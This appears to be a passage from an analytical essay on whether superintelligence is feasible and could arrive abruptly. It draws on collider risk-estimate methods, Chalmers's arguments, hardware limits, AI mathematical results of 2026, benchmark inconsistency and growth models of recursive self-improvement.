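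Physicists usually answer such worries by pointing to cosmic rays, particles from space that hit the Earth at enormous energies. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, give the figures for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the more powerful machine that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, runs near Geneva. Since the Earth formed, more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays have struck it with at least the energy of an LHC collision. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of about a hundred thousand complete runs of the LHC's experiments.

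When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, the debris flies on at close to the speed of light, but when two beams meet head-on in a collider, their momentum cancels out and the debris may hardly move. A fast strangelet would probably break apart as it ran into other nuclei, while a slow one might survive and start to grow. So the Moon's survival through billions of years of cosmic rays is weaker evidence that colliders are safe than it seems.

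Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore looked for natural collisions that would leave slow debris. In outline, they argued as follows:

1. Let p be the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^10 collisions a year.
2. In the space between the stars, two cosmic rays occasionally meet head-on with nearly equal energies. These collisions are like RHIC's, so they have the same chance p.
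3. The strangelets stay near where they formed and accumulate for ten billion years. When gas collapses into a new star, it takes them along, so a star like the Sun would contain about p × 10^16 of them.
4. A strangelet would convert its star into strange matter, and the explosion would look something like a supernova.
5. A typical galaxy has fewer than five supernovae every thousand years. Astronomers would have noticed if strangelets were adding half as many again, so p must be less than 10^-19.
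6. Multiplying by the number of collisions gives a risk of less than 2 × 10^-9 a year, or one in 500 million.

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the full argument. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. An error in the argument would not itself destroy the Earth, so the 0.3% has to be multiplied by the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong. The result would still be larger than the reported risk unless that chance was below about one in 1.5 million.

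*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Brookhaven's own safety review by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, describes a gap in the argument. A strangelet that lasted somewhat longer than a ten-millionth of a second would decay in space long before it reached a star, so it would cause no supernovae, but in a laboratory it might still last long enough to do harm.

The physicist Adrian Kent found simpler mistakes in how both teams described their results. Dar and colleagues had concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. But Kent (2003) pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that with a risk of one in 500 million every year for that long, the Earth would more likely than not be destroyed. In the first version of the Brookhaven review, Jaffe and colleagues had written that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin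 of error". They removed the phrase after Kent criticised it, and also tightened the bound to about one in 100,000.

Kent later suggested how good physicists could have made such a mistake. On the review's most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were nearly certain to produce a killer strangelet, cosmic rays would have produced about 10,000 of them on the Moon, which would almost certainly have been destroyed. The Moon's survival therefore sounds very reassuring, but it is hardly any evidence against a one in 10,000 risk. At that level of risk, cosmic rays would have produced only one killer strangelet on the Moon on average, and the chance of their producing none is e^-1, or 37%.

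Kent also converted the bounds into expected deaths. Over RHIC's planned ten years, Dar and colleagues' main bound allowed a risk of up to 2 × 10^-8, which is 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. Kent thought no government would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. But 120 is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and Kent stressed that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. In 2015 he corrected his paper because he had accidentally doubled one of the review's bounds.

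By then RHIC had been running for years, and Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had pointed out another problem with the safety case. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet. Even if a typical region of space were sterilised every 10,000 years, anyone alive to consider the question would find that their planet had survived. So the Earth's survival cannot by itself show that such catastrophes are rare.

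They tried to repair the argument. For black holes and strangelets, they could use the survival of other planets and old stars, because people would have lived to see those destroyed. This doesn't work for the collapse of empty space, which would destroy observers as soon as they could detect it, so they used the date of the Earth's formation instead. If regions of space were often destroyed, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that natural catastrophes of these kinds strike a planet at most about once in a billion years. Taking accelerator disasters to be at least a thousand times rarer, they put the risk from accelerators below 10^-12 a year.

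Kent replied, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, that this argument contained a fundamental error. If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate after they form, an early planet and a late one are equally likely to last long enough to produce observers, so the rate cannot be inferred from the Earth's formation date. This seems right for strangelets and black holes. It is less convincing for the collapse of empty space, the case for which Tegmark and Bostrom needed the date, because such a collapse would also prevent planets from forming afterwards. Kent's second, independent objection was that on Jaffe and colleagues' most cautious assumptions, accelerator disasters are only ten times rarer than natural ones.

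Ord and colleagues present Tegmark and Bostrom's paper as correcting a flaw and don't mention Kent's reply. The episode supports their method more strongly than they suggest, because physicists made mistakes in the original estimates, probably in the correction, and in the criticism.

### The case for the Large Hadron Collider

The LHC raised the question of black holes again. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the reasons for thinking the collider safe kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. In 2003 a CERN group relied on Hawking radiation, which should make black holes evaporate, and in 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it. Johnson, a law professor, thinks this may show that the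 researchers had chosen their conclusion in advance. But an honest group would also have replaced weak arguments with better ones. Either way, the record is a reason not to put P(not A) very low for any one of these arguments.

The final version of the case, Giddings and Mangano (2008), *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, has three layers of argument, so that it doesn't depend on any single one.

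Any black hole the LHC could make should decay almost at once. Hawking radiation is one reason. A more general reason is that quantum mechanics allows a heavy object to decay unless a conservation law forbids it, and no such law would prevent a black hole made from ordinary particles from decaying.

If the LHC's black holes were stable, most would still start with an electric charge, because they come from charged quarks. Cosmic rays would have made similar black holes, and their charge would have slowed them to a stop inside the Earth or the Sun, both of which have survived. The LHC's black holes could be dangerous only if they lost their charge, and the known process for losing it relies on quantum principles like those behind Hawking radiation.

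Suppose the black holes are both stable and neutral. In theories with extra dimensions, gravity is unusually strong at short distances and returns to normal at some crossover distance. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly to seriously harm the Earth within the Sun's remaining lifetime. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs, which are dense, burnt-out stars, but astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every case.

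If three independent arguments each had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. These three are not independent, but the connection between decay and charge strengthens the case for safety. Someone who is wrong about Hawking radiation is probably also wrong about how black holes lose their charge, and black holes that kept their charge would be harmless. Other connections weaken the case. For example, a serious misunderstanding of cosmic rays would undermine both the argument from charge and the one from white dwarfs.

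Ord and colleagues admired this structure but did not think it settled the matter. They asked what someone would have to believe to find the LHC acceptable. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths and 6.5 billion people are alive, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 × 10^-7. If the safety case has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, dividing the first probability by the second shows that the chance of disaster, given a flawed safety case, must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it would be overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

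The 0.15% figure is the most that someone with those limits could accept, not an estimate of the danger, and the actual chance might be far lower. The LHC has been colliding protons since 2009 without a disaster, but we would expect that whether the risk was one in ten million or one in ten trillion.

### Objections to the method

Jaffe and colleagues raise the best objection, which is that dangerous strangelets don't become any more likely if the arguments from the Moon and the stars fail. A strangelet disaster needs strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it to last, a collision to produce such a lump, and the lump to have a negative charge. Experts think each of these is unlikely. For black holes, a mistake in the theory might even remove the danger, since the LHC can make black holes only if some speculative ideas about extra dimensions are right.

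This is a good reason to think that P(X|not A) was very small for both colliders, perhaps well below 0.15%, but the term still belongs in the calculation. Someone who relies on the objection is making a second argument for safety, which can be checked for errors like the first.

Some people worry that the method would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, and the stakes are as high as for a collider. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They don't cancel when someone has described a mechanism by which only one of the two choices could cause the disaster, as physicists had for strangelets.

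The method also applies to itself, and Ord and colleagues work out what follows if they have made a mistake. Suppose a paper reports a risk of one in a billion. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept that figure, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million, the average is about one in ten million. So even a reader who strongly doubts the method should multiply the reported risk by about 100.

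People can reasonably assign a tiny probability to one of many similar outcomes when only one can happen. If a billion people each hold one lottery ticket, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion, and nobody raises it to one in a million in case they have misunderstood lotteries. As the LessWrong post explains, the lottery might be rigged, but it is no more likely to be rigged in Bob's favour than in anyone else's, so the possible error doesn't change his chance. The question of whether anyone will build a superintelligence has no such set of outcomes to count, so a very low probability has to come from an argument and can be only as reliable as that argument.

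### From colliders to AI

Suppose someone has read an argument that superintelligence is impossible and can find no mistake in it. Purely for illustration, say that there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong anyway, and that if it is wrong, there is a 20% chance that somebody will build a superintelligence this century. The formula gives

P(X) = 0 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01.

So this reader should give superintelligence a probability of 1%, even though they are 95% sure it is impossible. Other estimates give very different results. If the chance of an error is 1% and the chance of superintelligence given an error is 2%, the result is 0.02%. If those chances are 20% and 50%, the result is 10%.

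A chance of error as low as one in a thousand would be hard to justify here, because arguments about what minds and machines can do have been checked far less than the physics of cosmic rays. An argument also fails if it addresses the wrong question, which can happen when a theorem is flawless but its model doesn't fit. The Ingenia theorem, for example, covers every possible pattern of behaviour rather than the patterns people actually produce. Once someone finds such a flaw, P(not A) is close to 1 and the argument barely lowers the estimate.

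Having several arguments helps only if they can fail separately. Two independent arguments, each with a 5% chance of error, have a 1 in 400 chance of both being wrong. But if both assume that an intelligent machine must work like a brain, both fail if that assumption is false.

The objection that there may be no mechanism for harm even if the argument fails is also weaker for AI. Nobody was trying to make strangelets, and physicists had several separate reasons to think this couldn't happen, whereas several of the world's richest companies are trying to build more capable AI. A figure of 20% is therefore easier to defend for AI than for a collider disaster, but it has to come from evidence about whether a lab could succeed, not from the formula.

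Near-certain predictions of catastrophe also need correcting, because, as Ord and colleagues note, doubt about an argument lowers extremely high estimates just as it raises extremely low ones. Suppose someone argues that a superintelligence, once built, would have a 99.9% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Suppose also, again for illustration, that the argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if it is. The probability of catastrophe then falls to 0.999 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05, or about 96%. The chance of avoiding it rises from 0.1% to about 4%, which is 41 times as high.

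Even 5% is a low estimate of the chance of error in an argument with many informal steps about a machine that nobody has built. If the chance of error is 40%, the probability of catastrophe falls to about 68%. Some risk would remain even if the argument for catastrophe were wrong, because a mistake in it would not show that superintelligence is safe.

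## Judging the case that a lab could build it

Finding holes in the arguments that something is impossible does not show that anyone can do it. For superintelligence, the positive case starts with the human brain:

1. The brain is a physical object, about 1.4 kilograms of matter.
2. It has general intelligence, so some arrangement of matter produces general intelligence.
3. Engineers can eventually build what nature has built.
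4. So engineers can eventually build something with general intelligence.

The third step is the weak one. The Sun shows that matter can release energy by nuclear fusion, and physicists worked out the main reactions in the late 1930s, yet no fusion power station sells electricity today. Similarly, the brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible, but it does not show that people can build it, or that anything can be much more intelligent than a person.

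### Chalmers's arguments from emulation and evolution

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to close both gaps in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. An AI could count as a superintelligence on most definitions without coming near AI++. Chalmers argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Each claim holds only "absent defeaters", where defeaters are wars, bans, lack of interest or anything else that stops people from using an ability they have.

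His first argument for human-level AI is the emulation argument:

1. The brain is a machine, a complex system whose parts interact according to laws.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine, which means simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI.

Lucas and Penrose, who used Gödel's theorem to argue that the mind is not a computer, would reject this. Chalmers replies that the AI need not be a computer in the ordinary sense. If the brain relies on exotic quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers could build a device that uses them too. John Searle and Ned Block object that a system could behave just like a person and still lack a mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence by behaviour, because a machine that produced brilliant research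 would transform the world whether or not it understood the research. He gives more weight to the possibility that something non-physical helps control the brain. He sees little evidence for it, but does not consider the question entirely settled.

In practice, the second premise is the most doubtful. Chalmers supports it by saying that a simulation can match any physical process as closely as anyone likes. Even if he is right, a lab would still need a way to scan a brain and pay for the computing. Biologists published a map of the 302 neurons of a tiny worm in 1986, and for at least three decades nobody managed to simulate the worm faithfully from it. A wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience. In 2024 researchers published a map of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000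 times as many.

Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He grants that evolution may have needed enormous luck, and our own existence can't show how much. Crows and octopuses are better evidence because they solve problems well, their ancestors split from ours hundreds of millions of years ago, and we would be here to ask the question even if they had never become clever. So the early steps towards intelligence probably didn't need extraordinary luck, although the last step, to language and science, happened only once as far as anyone knows.

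Cost is another difficulty. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed about 10^41 operations. The largest AI training runs of 2025 probably used fewer than 10^27, a hundred trillion times less. Forethought estimates that training computation grows about 4.5-fold a year. Even at that rate, closing the gap would take more than twenty years, and the bill would exceed the world's income long before then. The argument therefore works only if engineers can find shortcuts.

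Engineers can probably build a superintelligent AI, because evolution was not directed at producing intelligence and worked under constraints that engineers don't have. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by MIRI, a research institute that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction, gives the example that the birth canal could not widen much without making it harder to walk upright, which limited brain size. Engineers can make an AI bigger by adding more chips.

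On the website of the think tank IEET, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had blurred the differences between natural selection, artificial selection and evolution inside a computer. The distinction matters because a programmer who wants to simulate evolution has to build a virtual world rich enough to reward intelligence. Pigliucci also thought the obstacle to AI was clearly not computing power or speed. Chalmers largely agreed, since he thought the main bottleneck was software.

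Getting from AI to AI+ requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction doesn't qualify because, as he points out, people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Emulation doesn't obviously qualify either, since a more accurate copy of Einstein's brain would only be more like Einstein. Chalmers bases the last step, to AI++, on Good's argument and on the assumption that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems.

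Labs built today's AI with machine learning rather than emulation or simulated evolution. Chalmers had listed machine learning as another possible route, and he expected it to be extendible because people can improve the learning method and train for longer. Labs have since done both many times. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

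### What a machine would gain from its hardware

A lab-built machine that reasoned no better than a good scientist could still get far more done, because its hardware would be faster than a brain and easier to copy.

The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second. Light in a glass fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second, more than a million times as fast. A nerve signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross the brain. Light in a fibre covers 300 kilometres in that time, so a computer 300 kilometres wide could pass a message from one side to the other as quickly as a brain can. MIRI also notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire.

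These figures compare components, so they don't imply that an AI will think ten million times faster than a person. A chip may need thousands of operations to imitate what one neuron does in a single step. Still, AI systems already write text and code much faster than people do.

Physics limits computation, but chips are still far from those limits. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A leading AI chip of 2023 used about 7 × 10^-13 joules for each arithmetic operation, enough to erase more than 200 million bits at Landauer's limit. Even if each operation had to erase 10,000 bits, the chip used over 20,000 times the minimum energy.

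Physics also limits the speed of computation. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Estimates for the brain vary enormously, but many are around 10^15. No engineer will get near Lloyd's figure, since that would require turning the whole kilogram into energy. But the gap is so large that limits on computation don't rule out greater-than-human intelligence.

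Copying may matter even more than speed. A scientist needs about 25 years of upbringing and education, and much of what she learns dies with her. Once a lab has trained an AI, it can run as many copies as it has chips for, and each copy starts with everything the first learned. Forethought estimates that the total cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total.

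None of this helps if the thinking isn't good enough to begin with. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would ever arrive at a human insight. It probably wouldn't. Speed would help a mind of human quality much more. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years proving Fermat's last theorem, and he would have needed less than three days if he had thought a thousand times faster. But Wiles worked mostly with pen and paper, whereas a biologist who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for cells to grow. Copying has limits too, since a million copies of one researcher may all get stuck at the same point.

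### What AI had done by December 2026

In 2010 nobody could test these arguments against a machine that did original research. By the end of 2026 such machines had produced many results to examine, especially in mathematics.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős had suggested in 1946 that arrangements like a suitably scaled square grid were essentially the best way to place points so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart, and the model found arrangements that do better. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, 2026).

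In November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the power of quantum computers. The proof shows that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question by reading parts of some data can't get by with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the company's system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

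In six papers dated 4 December, OpenAI presented an internal model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The standard four-dimensional sphere is the surface of a ball in five-dimensional space. According to the conjecture, any space that matches this sphere continuously, without tearing or gluing, also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³. The function and its inverse are both continuous, but the inverse is not smooth at zero, where its graph is vertical. Because another map might work where one fails, a disproof needs a space that matches the sphere continuously and a proof that every possible map between the two fails to be smooth in at least one direction. The papers construct infinitely many such spaces, and Lean, a program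 that checks proofs line by line, confirmed that one exists.

*OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (72news.ru, 2026) reports that the Stanford mathematician Ciprian Manolescu said the proof contains new ideas and builds partly on his own work. The report ranks the result with AI's solutions of the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem earlier in the year. It adds that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had obtained similar results but chose not to publish them.

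Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes an AI proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis, which says that certain problems are too hard to solve quickly, was widely believed, and hundreds of papers relied on it. The proof leaves P ≠ NP open and doesn't refute the Ingenia theorem, which depends on a different assumption. But it is a reason to be less sure of any impossibility argument that relies on what most experts believe about which problems are hard.

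These results make it very hard to maintain that AI can only rearrange what people already know. As recently as November 2025, El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) described current models as "narrow, statistically trained artefacts" and argued that progress was running out. It cited a rise in annual research spending from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But gains on any exam have to shrink as scores approach 100%. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) had already noted that MMLU was no longer a strong signal of progress because the best models matched or exceeded people on it.

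### Uneven ability

The same generation of models still makes elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

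The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

Some of the fall from 97% to 86% is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time and makes independent mistakes will get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the exam overstates how often models fail at easy things in general. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam in the six months before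 its release.

Unreliability is still a serious handicap on long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, though it can recover if it notices its mistakes and corrects them.

Some gaps are much wider. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, every model failed 61.8% of the counting items. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested, but trailed a Chinese model on color perception. Not every skill improved with better overall performance.

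Poor eyesight doesn't have to prevent great intellectual work. The French mathematician Bernard Morin, blind from childhood, helped work out how to turn a sphere inside out. But an AI that miscounts objects in a photograph would have trouble running a laboratory or reading a graph, so poor vision matters for some kinds of research and hardly at all for others.

### What success in one field shows about the rest

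We can safely assume that a person who solves a famous problem in topology can also count mugs, but these abilities don't go together in AI as they do in people. A mathematical breakthrough is therefore weaker evidence about an AI's other abilities than about a person's, and failing to count mugs is only weak evidence that an AI can't do science.

Scale AI said that a high score on its own test of very hard academic questions, Humanity's Last Exam, would demonstrate expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but would not by itself suggest that an AI could do research on its own. The mathematical results of 2026 go further, because models found proofs that specialists had missed for decades, and nobody already knew the answers. The models were able to do this whether or not an article from the University of Sydney (2026) was right to argue in January that people have intelligence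 first and use language to communicate it, whereas in a language model "there's nothing underneath" the language.

However, mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a program can check a proof written in a proof-checking language. A lab can therefore train a model on huge numbers of problems without paying a mathematician to mark the answers. The game of Go has the same advantage, since the rules determine who won. MIRI points out that AI took about a year to go from never winning a match against the weakest Go professionals to never losing one against the best, and expects other abilities to pass the human level just as quickly. This inference is reasonable for programming and other work that a computer can test, but much weaker for running a company or choosing which disease to study, where results take years and depend partly on luck.

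Chalmers separates the abilities that help an AI build better versions of itself, such as programming, from the abilities people care about, such as doing science. Progress in the first kind carries over to the second only if the two are connected, and he thinks this needs evidence in each case. But the connection can be indirect, because an AI that is bad at biology could still be good at building an AI that is good at biology. An AI that was superhuman only at mathematics and programming would not be a superintelligence, but it might help a lab build one.

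### Capability, power and slow adoption

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a different doubt in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and change how people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but their use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

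Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have far more power than people did ten thousand years ago because they have better technology, though their brains are much the same. So an AI that is more capable than any person would not automatically be more powerful than everyone, and people could decide how much power to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI could do much better than trained humans in some areas. For example, they predict that it will not meaningfully outperform teams of skilled people at forecasting world events, since much of what happens is too random for anyone to predict.

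Most of this concerns what happens after a lab succeeds, not whether it can. A system could be superintelligent even if every hospital and bank refused to use it. The point about randomness is relevant to feasibility, but only for some tasks. No system can be superhuman at predicting coin tosses, but there was evidently plenty of room to surpass the best people at mathematics.

*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply from the AI Futures Project, argues that people have taken up language models unusually fast, often without waiting for their employers to approve. Slow adoption elsewhere also wouldn't stop an AI company from using its own AI for research. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that using a tool is much easier than trusting it with important decisions, and the inconsistency that Kelly and colleagues measured is a good reason for a hospital to be slow.

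Their argument about power also has a weakness. If people owe their power to technology, then an AI that was better than people at inventing technology would have an obvious way to gain power, or would give one to whoever controlled it. This might be slow, because somebody would still have to build the inventions, which takes factories, money and permission.

Slow institutions are not necessarily reassuring either. Forethought compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century in which technology advanced at its usual pace but people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They would have to deal with the same number of new weapons and discoveries in a tenth of the thinking time.

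## Judging whether it could be sudden: the mathematics of self-improvement

Suppose a lab has an AI that does most of the work of improving AI. What happens next depends on whether each improvement makes the following one come sooner or later. Researchers often study this with a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is some measure of the AI's capability, dA/dt is the speed at which A grows, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how much a more capable system speeds up its own improvement. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed. If r is 2, doubling A quadruples the speed.

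Set k to 1 and start with A at 1. Dividing both sides by A^r and adding up over time gives an exact formula for each value of r:

| r | A at time t | A at t = 0.5 | A at t = 0.9 | A at t = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 |
| 1 | e^t | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 2 | 10 | 100 |

At t = 0.5 the three values are still close together. By t = 0.9 the system with r = 2 is far ahead, and at t = 1 its formula divides by zero.

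With r = 1/2, each doubling takes longer than the one before. With r = 1, every doubling takes the same time, 0.69, which is ordinary exponential growth. With r = 2, the first doubling takes 1/2, the next 1/4 and the next 1/8, so infinitely many doublings fit before t = 1. Ord uses the term "singular growth" for growth that reaches infinity at a finite time.

The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised that just setting the exponent to 2 had this effect. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he worked out that any exponent r above 1 is enough. With k = 1 and A starting at 1, A becomes infinite at t = 1/(r − 1), which is t = 10 for r = 1.1 and t = 100 for r = 1.01.

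### Where the exponent comes from

An exponent of 2 follows from a simple model of computer progress. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If the only change is that computers do the research instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, then the speed V obeys dV/dt = V², which has r = 2.

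Moravec's story leaves out the possibility that research gets harder. Economists have an equation that includes it, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 and several recent models of AI adapt:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). The exponent λ is at most 1 and measures how well research divides among many people. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers get only 1.41 times as much done, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Ord calls this the stepping-on-toes effect. The exponent β measures fishing out, the tendency for researchers to find the easy ideas first. If β is 0.5, then each time technology doubles, the growth rate that the same team produces falls by a factor of 1.41.

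With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate keeps falling. But suppose AI does the research, and let A be its efficiency, meaning how much research work it does per unit of computing. The amount of labour is then L = C × A, where C is the stock of computing power. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If C stays constant, this is the equation we started with, and r = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also uses up easy ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. With λ = 0.6, growth is singular if β = 0.4 (r = 1.2), but slower than exponential if β = 0.8 (r = 0.8), even though AI does all the research.

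Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that researchers usually judge whether r is above 1 for AI by looking at the past, when humans did the research. If algorithms improved faster than the research effort grew, the returns to effort outweighed the rising difficulty. In Jones's equation, steady growth means that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. So if effort grew 20% a year and algorithms improved 30% a year, λ is about 1.5 times β, and r is above 1.

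This gives only the ratio of λ to β, but the date of an explosion depends on their difference. A ratio of 1.5 fits both λ = 0.6 with β = 0.4, which puts the infinite point at t = 5 in the units used above, and λ = 0.15 with β = 0.1, which puts it at t = 20. If AI researchers get in each other's way badly, an explosion could be far off even with r above 1.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extended this kind of model to include several areas of research that help one another and an economy whose growth funds more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors led to a singularity within six years.

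Ord points out that models of this kind describe an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, because A measures how much work the AI can do, not how clever it is. He regards them as something like a lower bound, since an AI could also work on making its successors smarter. That seems right if the extra labour is good enough to make progress.

### Bostrom's equation

In his 2014 book, Bostrom used a looser equation that covers cleverness as well as quantity:

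Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. As *Superintelligence 6* notes, the equation is true by definition, so any prediction has to come from assumptions about the two quantities.

Bostrom expected optimization power to rise steeply after "crossover", the point where most of the effort to improve a system comes from the system itself. *Superintelligence 6* shows how far an ordinary company is from this point. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so Google's next improvement arrives only slightly sooner.

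If the system's effort after crossover is proportional to its intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential (r = 1). To get an infinite explosion, Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so that doubling a system's intelligence halves the effort needed to improve it by one more unit. Growth then has an exponent close to 2 once the system supplies most of the effort. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives the resulting timetable, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

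Bostrom offered these figures as an illustration. He got the falling recalcitrance by assuming that roughly constant human effort had doubled the power of computer systems every 18 months. The effort actually grew enormously, so the historical record supports his assumption much less than it seems to.

He had other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. A project that reached human level could buy more hardware, and its AI could quickly read the whole internet. A reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* objected that a lab would already have used any such easy gains on the way to human level. As the reader predicted, labs trained language models on much of the internet, using some of the largest computing clusters in the world, while those models were still far worse than people at most things.

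Recalcitrance could also rise. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) showed that if it rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra effort. Intelligence then grows by about the same amount each year, and there is no explosion. Bostrom thought a fast takeoff could happen even if recalcitrance rose moderately, provided that optimization power rose quickly enough, so Benthall wasn't quite right to say that Bostrom does not mention rising recalcitrance. If effort is proportional to intelligence, any rise in recalcitrance makes growth slower than exponential, though it could still be fast if k is large.

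### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the models so far, growth either is at most exponential or reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord thinks this makes infinity look too easy to reach.

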